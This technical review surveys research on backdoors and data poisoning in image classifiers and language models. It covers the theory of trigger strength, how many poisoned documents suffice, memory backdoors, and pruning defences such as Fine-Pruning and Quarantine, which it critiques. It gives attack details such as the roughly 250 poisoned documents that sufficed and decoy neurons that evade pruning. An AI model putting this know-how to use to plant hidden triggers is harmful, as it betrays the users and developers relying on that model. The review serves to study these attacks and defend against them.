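For squared error and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the learned weight along that direction is roughly aα/(b + cα²), where a, b and c do not depend on α. The weight rises with α until α = √(b/c), then falls.

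The formula is simple when the cloud centres are each a distance of 1 from the midpoint, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the penalty is negligible and training examples are plentiful. If φ is the poisoned share of the whole training set, the trigger weight is

φ(3 − 2φ)α / (2 + φ(2 − φ)α²)

With 5% poison and a test trigger of strength 5, the model gives these results:

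| Training strength | Trigger weight | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 16% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.069 | 41% | 83.9% |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 76% | 82.7% |
| 20 | 0.071 | 39% | 83.9% |

A training trigger of strength 20 does no better than one of strength 1. In the three-dimensional example, this is because a weight just above 0.05 is enough to flip every poisoned example when the training trigger adds 20 to z. A learner biased toward small weights can stop there, and a test trigger of strength 2 then raises the score by only about 0.1. A very weak training trigger fails because the poisoned examples look too much like ordinary examples with wrong labels.

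In the same model, more poison moves the peak to weaker triggers, from a strength of about 10 with 1% poison to 4.5 with 5% and 2.4 with 20%, roughly in proportion to 1/√φ. Adding poison usually increases the trigger weight, but reduces it slightly when the training trigger is very strong, above about 47 with 5% poison and 10.5 with 20%.

Flynn and colleagues also prove that the trigger weight peaks at a finite strength for logistic regression, a common linear classifier. They tested this on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate and a small patch in the corner of each image. Attack success peaked and then declined for both logistic regression and ResNet-18, a deep network that their proofs don't cover.

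In these tests, clean accuracy rose with training strength because strongly marked examples are easier to separate and interfere less with the main task. The theory attributes the rise to noise from the limited number of training examples. The simplified model above leaves out this noise.

They also find that the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least. An unused direction is the extreme case, since clean data don't vary in it at all. Their result therefore extends the idea of spare room to data that fill every direction, although the attacker then needs stronger triggers or more poisoned data.

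### Why learned features need weaker triggers

Linear models cannot learn a new feature that responds to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, add one such feature to a linear model:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The feature u · x measures how far an input lies in direction u, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the square of this feature. With β = 0, the model is linear. For the model that learns features, u is set to the direction that best detects the trigger against the background noise, and the other parameters are trained.

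Let π be the poisoned share of the attacked class, and let A be the trigger's strength in units of the noise along its direction. When π is small and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, its effect grows as follows:

1. In the linear model, training produces a trigger weight proportional to πA. A triggered input lies a distance A along that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πA².
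2. In the model with a feature, poisoned examples have a squared feature of around A², so training produces a β proportional to πA². A triggered input multiplies this by A² again, and its score changes in proportion to πA⁴.

In a linear model, the attack success rate stays constant if πA² does, so the required trigger strength A scales as π^(−1/2). With the learned feature, πA⁴ has to stay constant, so the required strength scales as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poison π by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger with the learned feature.

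Their formulas give the strength required for a 90% attack success rate. Here the class centres are 1.5 noise units from the midpoint, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%:

| Poisoned share of the attacked class | Strength, linear model | Strength, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

At these small shares, the backdoor's success rate levels off at about 98.5% in both models, however strong the trigger is, because noise leaves a few triggered inputs correctly classified. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so a small amount of poison barely affects it.

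Triggers are easiest to implant in directions where the data vary little, as Flynn and colleagues found. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, because it divides the trigger's length by the noise along its direction, although they write that high-variance directions are easier.

The advantage depends on how well the learned feature matches the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 64% to 95% of the maximum. By their estimate, the feature matters more than the linear part once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, where π is the poisoned fraction of the data. That threshold is 32% with 1% poison and 10% with 0.01%. A random, untrained feature in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, would typically reach about 2%.

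The experiments support the two exponents, though the main test used synthetic data drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as real images. In another comparison, on the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, a weak trigger with 1% of the data poisoned succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, where the theory predicts no difference, so the models seem to have differed in more than their response to the trigger. More convincingly, networks that learned features needed weaker triggers than the same networks with nearly fixed features, at every poisoning rate tested.

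### Comparing the three theories

| | Manoj and Blum | Flynn and colleagues | Seddik and Seddik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Some available classifier is perfect | Overlapping Gaussian clouds | Overlapping Gaussian clouds |
| Learner | Any class with finite VC dimension, zero training error | Linear, with a penalty on large weights | Linear, or with one quadratic feature |
| Training data | Finite | Finite or unlimited | Unlimited |
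| Test trigger | Same as in training | Fixed while training strength varies | Same as in training |
| Effect of a stronger training trigger | Not studied | Success peaks, then falls | Success rises to a ceiling |

The apparent contradiction in the last row comes from the theories' different assumptions about the test trigger. Success also rises to a ceiling in Flynn and colleagues' linear model if the test trigger is always as strong as the training trigger. With class centres 1 noise unit from the midpoint, the ceiling in both theories approaches 97.7% as the poisoned share becomes very small.

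Both 2026 theories also show that a memorisation capacity of zero may offer little protection against backdoors. A linear classifier has no spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's strict sense when clean data fill every direction, but an attacker with a strong enough trigger can still succeed more than 97% of the time. Neither theory limits the number of weights, so they don't predict how pruning would change the trigger strength or the amount of poison an attacker needs.

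Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result helps explain why, as Souly and colleagues found, the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of the training set. But Seddik and Seddik's formulas depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, so for a fixed trigger strength, doubling the clean data means roughly doubling the poisoned data, with or without a learned feature. Manoj and Blum's bound does give a number of poisoned examples that doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but only for a learner that fits every training example.

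## How model size and the number of triggers affect memorisation

Theories of spare capacity cover whether a model can hold a trigger, but not how large the model must be. Experiments have varied model size, the share of weights that training may change, the number of triggers, and the amount of content each trigger produces. One trigger with one output needs so little capacity that using a smaller model is unlikely to prevent it from being learned. Thousands of separate outputs need far more, although training often fails to store them long before the weights reach their capacity.

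### Limiting fine-tuning

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried to stop models from learning triggers by restricting fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model with about 125 million weights, on poisoned versions of text datasets, including SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In their account, the model first learns features that most examples share, which serve the main task, and later learns the rarer link between trigger and label. A defender who restricts training enough can stop the model after it learns the main task but before it learns the trigger.

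They restricted training by narrowing a bottleneck in the network that generates the adapter's weights, making fewer passes through the data, and lowering the learning rate. In the table, the trigger is a fixed sentence inserted into the review.

| What changed | Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck width | 32 | 94.6% | 100% |
| | 4 | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| | 1 | 92.8% | 42.2% |
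| Passes through the data | 10 | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| | 2 | 93.0% | 87.0% |
| | 1 | 90.8% | 35.2% |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 94.8% | 100% |
| | 0.000001 | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| | 0.0000005 | 91.6% | 60.8% |

Triggers made of rare words were easier to suppress. With another type of adapter, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

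A model without a backdoor also gets some triggered reviews wrong, so the rate can stay above zero even after a backdoor is removed. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this on SST-2 using BERT, a similar language model, trained on clean data. BERT gave the attacker's label to 11% of reviews with rare words inserted and 22% of those with a sentence inserted. A rate of 8.1% therefore suggests that the rare-word backdoor was gone, while 42.2% suggests that part of the sentence backdoor remained.

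The restrictions suppress rare material of any kind. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles to be sorted by topic. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on reviews, but from 95.4% to 71.2% on news. Using this method as a defence may therefore also remove legitimate skills that the model learns from few training examples.

### What the bottleneck restricts

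Zhu and colleagues describe the narrower bottleneck as a reduction in capacity, but their method does not seem to limit which adapters training can reach. Leaving out constant terms, it generates the adapter's weights v as

v = P · s

where s holds one number per bottleneck unit and P has one row for each adapter weight. Training adjusts P as well as s. With a single bottleneck unit, s is one number, and every adapter weight still has its own entry in P. If s is 0.5 and the adapter needs the weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), then P = (0.4, −0.2, 0.8) produces them exactly. Any adapter remains possible as long as s isn't zero.

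The width of the bottleneck affects training speed. Each unit contributes to every change in v, so at the same learning rate 32 units should change the adapter roughly 32 times as fast as one. Narrowing the bottleneck may therefore work much like lowering the learning rate. Consistent with this, the features the model had learned by the end of training with a width of 1 resembled those from early in training with a width of 256.

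Training only a small share of the weights does not by itself prevent a model from learning a trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary adapters, including LoRA, gave little protection under normal settings. This fits Adewuyi and colleagues' finding that a random 1% of a model's weights can be enough to learn a task. Changing few weights can also be a disadvantage if the pre-trained model already contains a backdoor. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that attackers could exploit this kind of fine-tuning because it updates only a subset of the weights or a few extra ones.

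### Whether the task or the trigger comes first

Other researchers have found that networks learn poisoned examples before clean ones. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes. The same paper notes that an earlier report of networks learning clean examples first covered only simple attacks like *BadNets*.

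Liu and colleagues built a defence on the assumption that triggers are easy to learn. They train a shallow model, made from the first few layers of a language model, together with a full-sized main model, and combine the two models' probabilities:

combined = softmax(log p + β · log b)

Here p comes from the main model, b comes from the shallow one, and β sets the shallow model's influence. Suppose there are two labels, β is 1, and the shallow model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 on a poisoned review. If the main model gives that label 0.5, the combined probability is 0.99. The push on the main model's score is one minus the combined probability, or 0.01. Training the main model alone would give a push of 0.5, 50 times as large. Because the shallow model already predicts the label, the main model learns little about the trigger. After training, users run only the main model.

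With an added step to handle wrong labels, this method cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger on SST-2 from 97.8% to 6.1%. Clean accuracy was 91.2%, the same as for a model trained on clean data. On Llama-2-7B, the method cut the success rate of a mixture of triggers from 91.9% to 16.3%. The results show that a few layers can hold a trigger, but not that a full-sized model learns the trigger first, because how many layers a trigger needs is a separate question from when the model learns it.

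Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in pre-training and learning rate. The networks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* were not pre-trained on ImageNet, and their learning rate was not low. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained VGG-16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, it learned most of the main task before it learned a small patch trigger. But restricting training did not stop the network from learning a trigger blended into the whole image.

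A linear model shows how these conditions could reverse the order. If its features are uncorrelated and it minimises squared error by gradient descent, the weight on each feature approaches its final value at a rate proportional to

(share of examples with the feature) × (size of the feature)²

Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned and every example has a feature that is useful for the main task. This feature is large in a pre-trained network but small in an untrained one. The sizes below are illustrative.

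| Situation | Rate for the task | Rate for the trigger | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, small trigger | 1 × 1² = 1 | 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 | Task, 20 times faster |
| Pre-trained network, trigger that changes the whole input | 1 × 1² = 1 | 0.05 × 5² = 1.25 | Trigger, slightly faster |
| Untrained network, small trigger | 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 | Trigger, 5 times faster |

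A lower learning rate slows learning of the task and the trigger equally, so it can prevent the network from learning the trigger only when the network is already further along in learning the task. Deep networks also learn new features during training, which this model does not include.

Zhu and colleagues' results with different amounts of poisoned data fit the same pattern. At a bottleneck width of 1, increasing the poisoned share from 2.5% to 12.5% raised the success rate of a rare-word trigger only from 10.2% to 14.5%. A trigger that rewrites the whole sentence in an unusual grammatical form succeeded 42.1% of the time with 10% poisoned data and 65.9% with 20%.

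### How many poisoned examples a trigger needs

Souly and colleagues pre-trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to test how the amount of poisoned data needed changes with model size. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In their main experiments, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, so it had no particular passage to memorise.

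The linear model suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share. Suppose n of N documents contain the trigger and the model sees each document once. The model learns the trigger at a rate proportional to n/N per step, and the number of steps is proportional to N. Total progress on the trigger is therefore proportional to n, regardless of the amount of clean text. Clean documents don't reverse that progress because they don't contain the trigger's feature. The argument assumes that the step size and the number of documents per step stay the same, but developers often change one or both when training larger models.

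Seddik and Seddik's formulas assume that training continues until the weights stop improving. At that point, clean examples from overlapping classes limit the trigger response, which is why the formulas depend on the poisoned share of the data. A large language model that sees most documents once may stop training well before then.

Fine-tuning can require even fewer examples. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to respond to triggers with behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 to 20 examples of each trigger were enough to make it work nearly every time. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 90 poisoned examples to train a backdoor that responds to the input's length instead of particular words.

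### The room a simple trigger takes up

Morris and colleagues' experiments with random text can be used to estimate roughly how much of a model's capacity a trigger uses. Suppose a four-token trigger leads to one fixed output of 60 tokens, and the pair is as random as one of their sequences, which each took 704 bits. At 3.51 bits per weight, the pair would use the capacity of about 200 weights. A model with a million weights could hold about 5,000 such pairs, so a single one would use around 0.02% of its capacity.

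The number of bits needed to store a trigger and its output does not depend on how many poisoned documents contain the pair, because each document repeats the same rule. A thousand triggers with unrelated outputs need about 704,000 bits, since one output does not help the model predict another. They need fewer bits if the outputs resemble one another or are ordinary text that the model already predicts fairly well.

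Both estimates leave out the weights needed for computation. The network must also recognise the trigger wherever it appears and override its normal answer, so 200 weights are probably too few in practice.

### Several triggers in one model

Li and colleagues tested four triggers, separately and together in one model. One made the model refuse harmful requests, one added a fixed style of opening, one unlocked privileged answers and one made the model give a fixed identity. For each behaviour, they used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without it.

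When trained separately, all four triggers worked every time on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B. On Gemma-2-9B, the refusal and identity triggers did too, but the style trigger worked 94% of the time and the access trigger 82%. Without a trigger, the models showed the behaviour at most 4% of the time. When Li and colleagues put all four triggers into the same model, Llama-3.1 and Qwen largely kept their nearly perfect rates, but Gemma's access trigger worked much less often.

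Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviours compete for shared internal resources. A shortage of weights is an unlikely cause, because Qwen is smaller than Gemma and kept all four behaviours. The access trigger was also Gemma's least reliable one when trained alone, so adding the others may have disrupted a weakly learned response. Their comparison covers how often the triggers worked, not whether four triggers harm general ability more than one.

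Liu and colleagues tested a mixture of rare words, an inserted sentence and an unusual grammatical form as triggers for the same label. The undefended BERT model gave the attacker's label to 96.8% of triggered film reviews, and its clean accuracy was 89.6%. With the grammatical trigger alone and the same 20% share of poisoned data, clean accuracy was 89.7%. A model trained on clean data scored 91.2%. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the amount of poisoned data, with no visible further loss from the two extra triggers.

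### One rule or a thousand exceptions

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared a simple trigger with many separate pieces of content. They trained small transformers from scratch on either number sequences or Wikipedia text. One version of each model repeated a single token until the end of the sequence when it saw a trigger. Another had to memorise 1,000 sequences in which random positions had been shifted up or down by one.

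| Training data | Weights | What the model had to learn | Share reproduced | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 814,000 | One trigger and one output | 99.5% | 97.0% accuracy |
| Number sequences | 814,000 | 1,000 altered sequences | 34.7% | 97.0% accuracy |
| Wikipedia | 7.2 million | One trigger and one output | 100% | Perplexity 63.2 |
| Wikipedia | 7.2 million | 1,000 altered passages | 13.1% | Perplexity 56.9 |

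The models learned the trigger within five passes through the data, but learned the altered sequences gradually. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the trigger on number sequences held out of training, so learning it meant learning a rule that worked on new inputs. The altered sequences follow no rule, so the model has to store each one separately.

Even so, the altered sequences should have fitted easily. Each position can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, which takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to record. The test covers the last 50 tokens of each sequence, so all 1,000 sequences need at most about 79,000 bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, 814,000 weights can store about 2.9 million bits, more than 35 times as much.

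The low scores probably stem more from how the models were trained and tested than from a lack of capacity. Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia passages between one and 1,000 times, and the models memorised the more frequent ones better. The test is also demanding because the prompt contains only the unaltered first half of a sequence, with no sign that the model should produce an altered second half. A trigger, by contrast, marks exactly when the model should change its behaviour.

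Deeper models memorised more of the altered sequences, and models trained on more clean data memorised fewer. Sakarvadia and colleagues note that earlier work on larger models also found that memorisation increased with size. But in models this far below their estimated capacity, extra weights may help mainly by making the sequences easier to learn.

### Storing images in a classifier

In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) describe a memory backdoor, which requires a network to memorise much more. They trained image classifiers to do their normal job and also to reproduce training images when given special index patterns. For CIFAR-100, each pattern retrieves a 10 × 10 patch in one colour channel. An image has nine patches in three channels, so it needs 27 patterns, and 5,000 images need 135,000. These patterns work like triggers, except that each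 one has its own output.

The table compares the amount stored with both scores. Similarity is 1 for a perfect copy. Each stored image has 2,700 values of 8 bits, and the raw bits per weight is the total number of bits in the stored images divided by the number of weights.

| Network | Weights | Images stored | Raw bits per weight | Similarity | Accuracy | Accuracy with nothing stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
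| Simple convolutional network | 27.6 million | 100 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 61.5% | 61.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 million | 200 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| | | 400 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Vision transformer | 21.3 million | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| | | 5,000 | 5.1 | 0.92 | 62.2% | 71.4% |
| | | 12,000 | 12.2 | 0.74 | 61.3% | 71.4% |
| | | 15,000 | 15.2 | 0.70 | 60.0% | 71.4% |

The transformer stores 5,000 images better than VGG-16 stores 200, although the two networks have similar numbers of weights. Part of the difference seems to be how easily each network recognises the index pattern that acts as the trigger. When Luzon and colleagues shrank the marks in this pattern from 3 × 3 pixels to one pixel, VGG-16's similarity score for 200 images fell from 0.73 to 0.37, even though the number of weights and the stored images were unchanged. Poor recall can therefore come from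 a trigger that the network does not recognise well.

In the transformer, similarity falls gradually, with no sharp limit. It is nearly perfect at 2.0 raw bits per weight and clearly worse at 12.2, which is consistent with the limit of roughly 3.5 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. This may be a coincidence, because photographs compress well and a blurred copy takes fewer bits. Another transformer, built to label each pixel of a brain scan, memorised its entire training set of about 3,000 scans. Those scans amount to roughly 54 raw bits per weight, so the network must have relied heavily on what they had in common or kept only approximate copies. On MNIST, networks given too many images to store began to return an average image of the digit's class.

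By contrast, classification accuracy falls little further after the first 2,000 stored images. The transformer is 9.5 percentage points less accurate with 2,000 images than with none, and 11.4 points less accurate with 15,000. If the images were gradually taking up capacity that classification needed, the loss should grow much more.

The training procedure may account for part of the initial drop, because it favours storage. Luzon and colleagues multiplied the storage error by 100 when adding it to the classification error, and decided when to stop training by how well the network reproduced the images. The scan-labelling network lost only about four points on its normal task, perhaps because it already produces an output the size of an image.

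Luzon and colleagues also found that larger networks stored more images, but capacity grew more slowly than the number of weights. They trained every size for the same number of passes, so the larger networks might have stored more with longer training.

They also stored text in a language model with 783 million weights, using a separate key for each passage. With 1,000 programming solutions stored, 97% of the reproduced programs did the same job as the originals, as judged by GPT-4o. With 10,000 stored, the share was 96%, and the model scored 28% on its normal programming task, compared with 31% for a model with nothing stored. Answers to general instructions were harder to reproduce. The model reproduced 20% of them with nearly the same meaning when it stored 1,000, and 27% when it stored 5,000. Since recall improved as the number of stored answers grew, a lack of room can't explain the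 low scores.

### Model size and sparsity

None of these experiments varies sparsity while training on poisoned data. Shrinking a network changes its depth or width, and an adapter limits which weights training can change but still uses the whole pre-trained network. A more direct test would fix random masks at several densities before training, then measure clean accuracy and attack success at each density. Pruning a network that has already learned the trigger is a different test, because every weight was available during learning.

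The direct test would probably find that storage capacity doesn't prevent a sparse network from learning a simple trigger. At 95% sparsity, a LeNet with 266,000 weights keeps 13,300, which could store about 46,600 bits at 3.5 bits each. A black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels on an MNIST image takes 9 bits to specify, its position takes fewer than 10, and the target digit takes 3.3. The whole rule needs about 22 bits, less than 0.05% of the estimated capacity. If a backdoor failed at this sparsity, the likely causes would be that the remaining connections could not detect the pattern or that training had not found a way to use them.

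## Where pruning finds the trigger in image classifiers

A simple trigger rule needs so little capacity that a network could store it almost anywhere. Researchers have looked for it by pruning image classifiers and checking which behaviour fails first. In 2018, deleting rarely active neurons removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy on clean images. In 2022, deleting the smallest weights seemed to leave a tiny subnetwork that responded to the trigger but could no longer classify clean images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a broken network that gives nearly every image the target label would score about the same.

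### Neurons that clean images leave inactive

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons fire only when the trigger is present. They assumed that a backdoor uses neurons the main task doesn't need, which a defender can find without knowing the trigger:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
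2. Delete the least active neuron and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy has fallen by more than 4%.

Pruning was tested on three backdoored networks: a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note, and a spoken-digit classifier triggered by a noise pattern. Removing the first neurons changed nothing, because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Attack success dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer were gone, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level.

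The table gives attack success rates. "Fine-pruning" means pruning followed by a little more training on clean data.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Clean training only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures are high partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

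Clean training alone often failed to remove backdoors because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient from clean data, so its weights don't change. But clean training alone completely removed the face recogniser's backdoor, so its trigger must have depended partly on weights that clean faces also use, perhaps in earlier layers.

An attacker can also make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues removed the inactive neurons from a clean network, trained the backdoor into what remained, and then put the removed neurons back as decoys. In the speech and traffic networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons. Pruning deleted the decoys first, and in the face recogniser, attack success did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%.

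Traffic signs were the only task where clean training worked better against this attack than against the ordinary backdoor. It cut attack success from 90% to 42% for this attack and from 99% to 92% for the ordinary one. On spoken digits it did slightly worse, leaving attack success at 52% for this attack and 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor, and on faces it removed both completely. In principle, clean training should work better against this attack, because the shared neurons get a gradient from clean data.

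### From neurons to single weights

Sensitivity to disturbance, like inactivity, may be a sign of a backdoor neuron. A 2021 method, adversarial neuron pruning, deletes the neurons whose disturbance most easily causes wrong answers, on the assumption that these carry the backdoor. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared this method with their own defence, testing it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set as clean data. Pruning lowered average attack success from 98.0% to 12.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 88.5% to 79.1%. Attack success after pruning ranged from 0.05% to 33.4% across the ten attacks.

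Both methods delete whole neurons, which is too coarse when one neuron responds to both an ordinary feature and the trigger. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 1.0a + 3.0b), where a is the ordinary feature and b is the trigger. Deleting the neuron removes both responses, while deleting the weight of 3.0 removes only the response to the trigger. Magnitude pruning would instead delete the smaller weight of 1.0 first and keep the weight on the trigger. If backdoors tend to rely on large weights, magnitude pruning should therefore isolate them rather than remove them.

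Chen and colleagues' *Quarantine* (2022) reports a similar result. Earlier studies had pruned a network and then trained it on clean data, so it was hard to tell which step had weakened the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used only the poisoned training set and assumed that whoever did the pruning knew nothing about the attack.

### How *Quarantine* chooses a subnetwork

The procedure adapts iterative magnitude pruning:

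1. Run the usual pruning rounds on the poisoned data, removing 20% each time and resetting to weights from early in training.
2. At each sparsity to be examined, skip the reset. The surviving weights θ keep their trained values, which gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ.
3. Train a copy of this subnetwork for ten more steps on the poisoned data, with the same mask. Call the result m ⊙ θ′.
4. Measure the training error E of networks along the straight line between the two, and calculate a score.
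5. Choose the subnetwork with the highest score.

The score is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends:

score = max E(α(m ⊙ θ) + (1 − α)(m ⊙ θ′)) − ½[E(m ⊙ θ) + E(m ⊙ θ′)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues took the idea from Frankle and colleagues' stability test. They expect the score to be close to zero if the data contain no backdoor, because the two subnetworks should then have similar errors.

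A network without a backdoor can also get a positive score, even if the error never rises above its value at the worse end of the line. The highest error on the line is at least the error at that end, so the score is always at least half the difference between the errors at the two ends. If ten steps lower the error from 0.90 to 0.70, the average is 0.80 and the score is at least 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The subnetwork in step 2 has lost a fifth of its weights without any retraining, so a fast recovery wouldn't be surprising in a clean network either. Frankle and colleagues' test is less affected by this problem because it compares two fully trained networks.

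Chen and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, poisoning 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a grey or coloured 5 × 5 patch in the upper right corner. They also tested an attack that leaves labels unchanged.

The results depend on sparsity:

- Below 90%, the subnetworks kept both their clean accuracy and their attack success, so ordinary pruning did not remove the backdoor.
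- Above 99%, the two measures separated. With the coloured patch, the chosen subnetwork of a ResNet-20 had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%.
- With the grey patch, the highest score came at a sparsity above 99.97%.

Chen and colleagues call the chosen subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket", although, unlike an ordinary winning ticket, it does not match the full network on clean images. In their appendix, they put the density of the 94.49% subnetwork at 0.05%. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so this would leave around 135 across some 20 layers.

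### A network that nearly always gives the target label

Chen and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork contains nearly all the information about the trigger and almost none about the main task. But a network that output the target class for every image would have a clean accuracy of 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Its attack success rate would be 100%, because Chen and colleagues count all test images, including those that belong to the target class.

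A network that never uses the trigger can reproduce the reported scores exactly. Suppose it assigns the target label to 9,449 of the 10,000 test images, including all 1,000 that belong to the target class, and classifies 138 of the other 551 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 1,138 out of 10,000, or 11.38%. If adding the trigger changes none of its predictions, its attack success rate is 94.49%.

Such behaviour is quite plausible at this sparsity. If pruning removes every weight in a layer, that layer's output no longer depends on the image. Connections in a residual network bypass some layers, so some information about the image may still reach the network's output, but with about seven weights per layer that output could easily be almost constant.

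A broken network may also favour the target class because relabelling makes that class the largest. If the attacker relabels 500 images from the other nine classes, the target class has 5,500 training examples and each of the others has about 4,944. A network that gives every image the same label is then right most often on the poisoned data if it gives the target label. This doesn't apply to the attack that leaves labels unchanged, because the classes stay the same size.

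The missing measurement is how often the subnetwork gives the target label to clean images from other classes:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Clean images of other classes given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the target label | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects the trigger, otherwise guesses | About 10% | 100% | About 10% |
| *Quarantine*'s subnetwork | 11.38% | 94.49% | Not reported |

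Neither the paper nor its appendix gives this number. Chen and colleagues could have measured it without training anything new, since they had already run the clean test images through the subnetwork.

### What the recovered triggers add

The best evidence against the constant-answer explanation comes from a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, they searched for the smallest patch that makes a network give that label to a set of images. The label with the smallest patch is the suspected target. They ran the search on the original dense network and on the chosen subnetwork, by default using 100 images of random noise.

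| Network and data | Trigger | Patch size, dense | Success, dense | Patch size, subnetwork | Success, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Grey | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coloured | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Labels unchanged | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Coloured | 83.3 | 33.6% | 15.0 | 100% |
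| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Coloured | 149.9 | 13.8% | 132.7 | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, nine ImageNet classes | Coloured | 13.9 (wrong label) | 9.8% | 193.1 | 98.7% |

If a network gave every image the target label, even without a patch, the search should shrink the patch to zero. The sizes in the table are clearly above zero, so the subnetwork probably did not always give the target label. Noise images leave some doubt, because a network could treat them differently from photographs, but the size was still 40.4 when the search for the coloured trigger started from 100 clean photographs.

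It could still have given nearly every image the same label. In the example that matched the reported scores, five or six of every 100 images get some other label, and the search would need a patch to change those. The way size is measured can also keep it above zero. Size is the sum of how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a faint covering of 0.03 per pixel adds up to about 31, close to the 29.8 in the table. However, Chen and colleagues' pictures show more tightly clustered patches from the subnetworks than from the dense networks, which counts against a uniformly faint patch.

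The success rates are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they tested each recovered trigger on the original dense network or on the subnetwork it came from. If a subnetwork gives almost every image the target label, any patch would succeed on it nearly every time.

Results in the appendix suggest that the researchers tested the recovered triggers on the subnetwork, not the dense network. They also recovered triggers from subnetworks with low clean accuracy and low attack success. These triggers pointed to the wrong labels, yet several reached success rates of 52% to 64% on CIFAR-10, and one reached 99.6% on ImageNet. Such rates would be surprising for small patches aimed at unrelated classes on an accurate dense network, but not on a damaged network that already favours those classes. A fair comparison would test all the recovered triggers on the same dense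 network.

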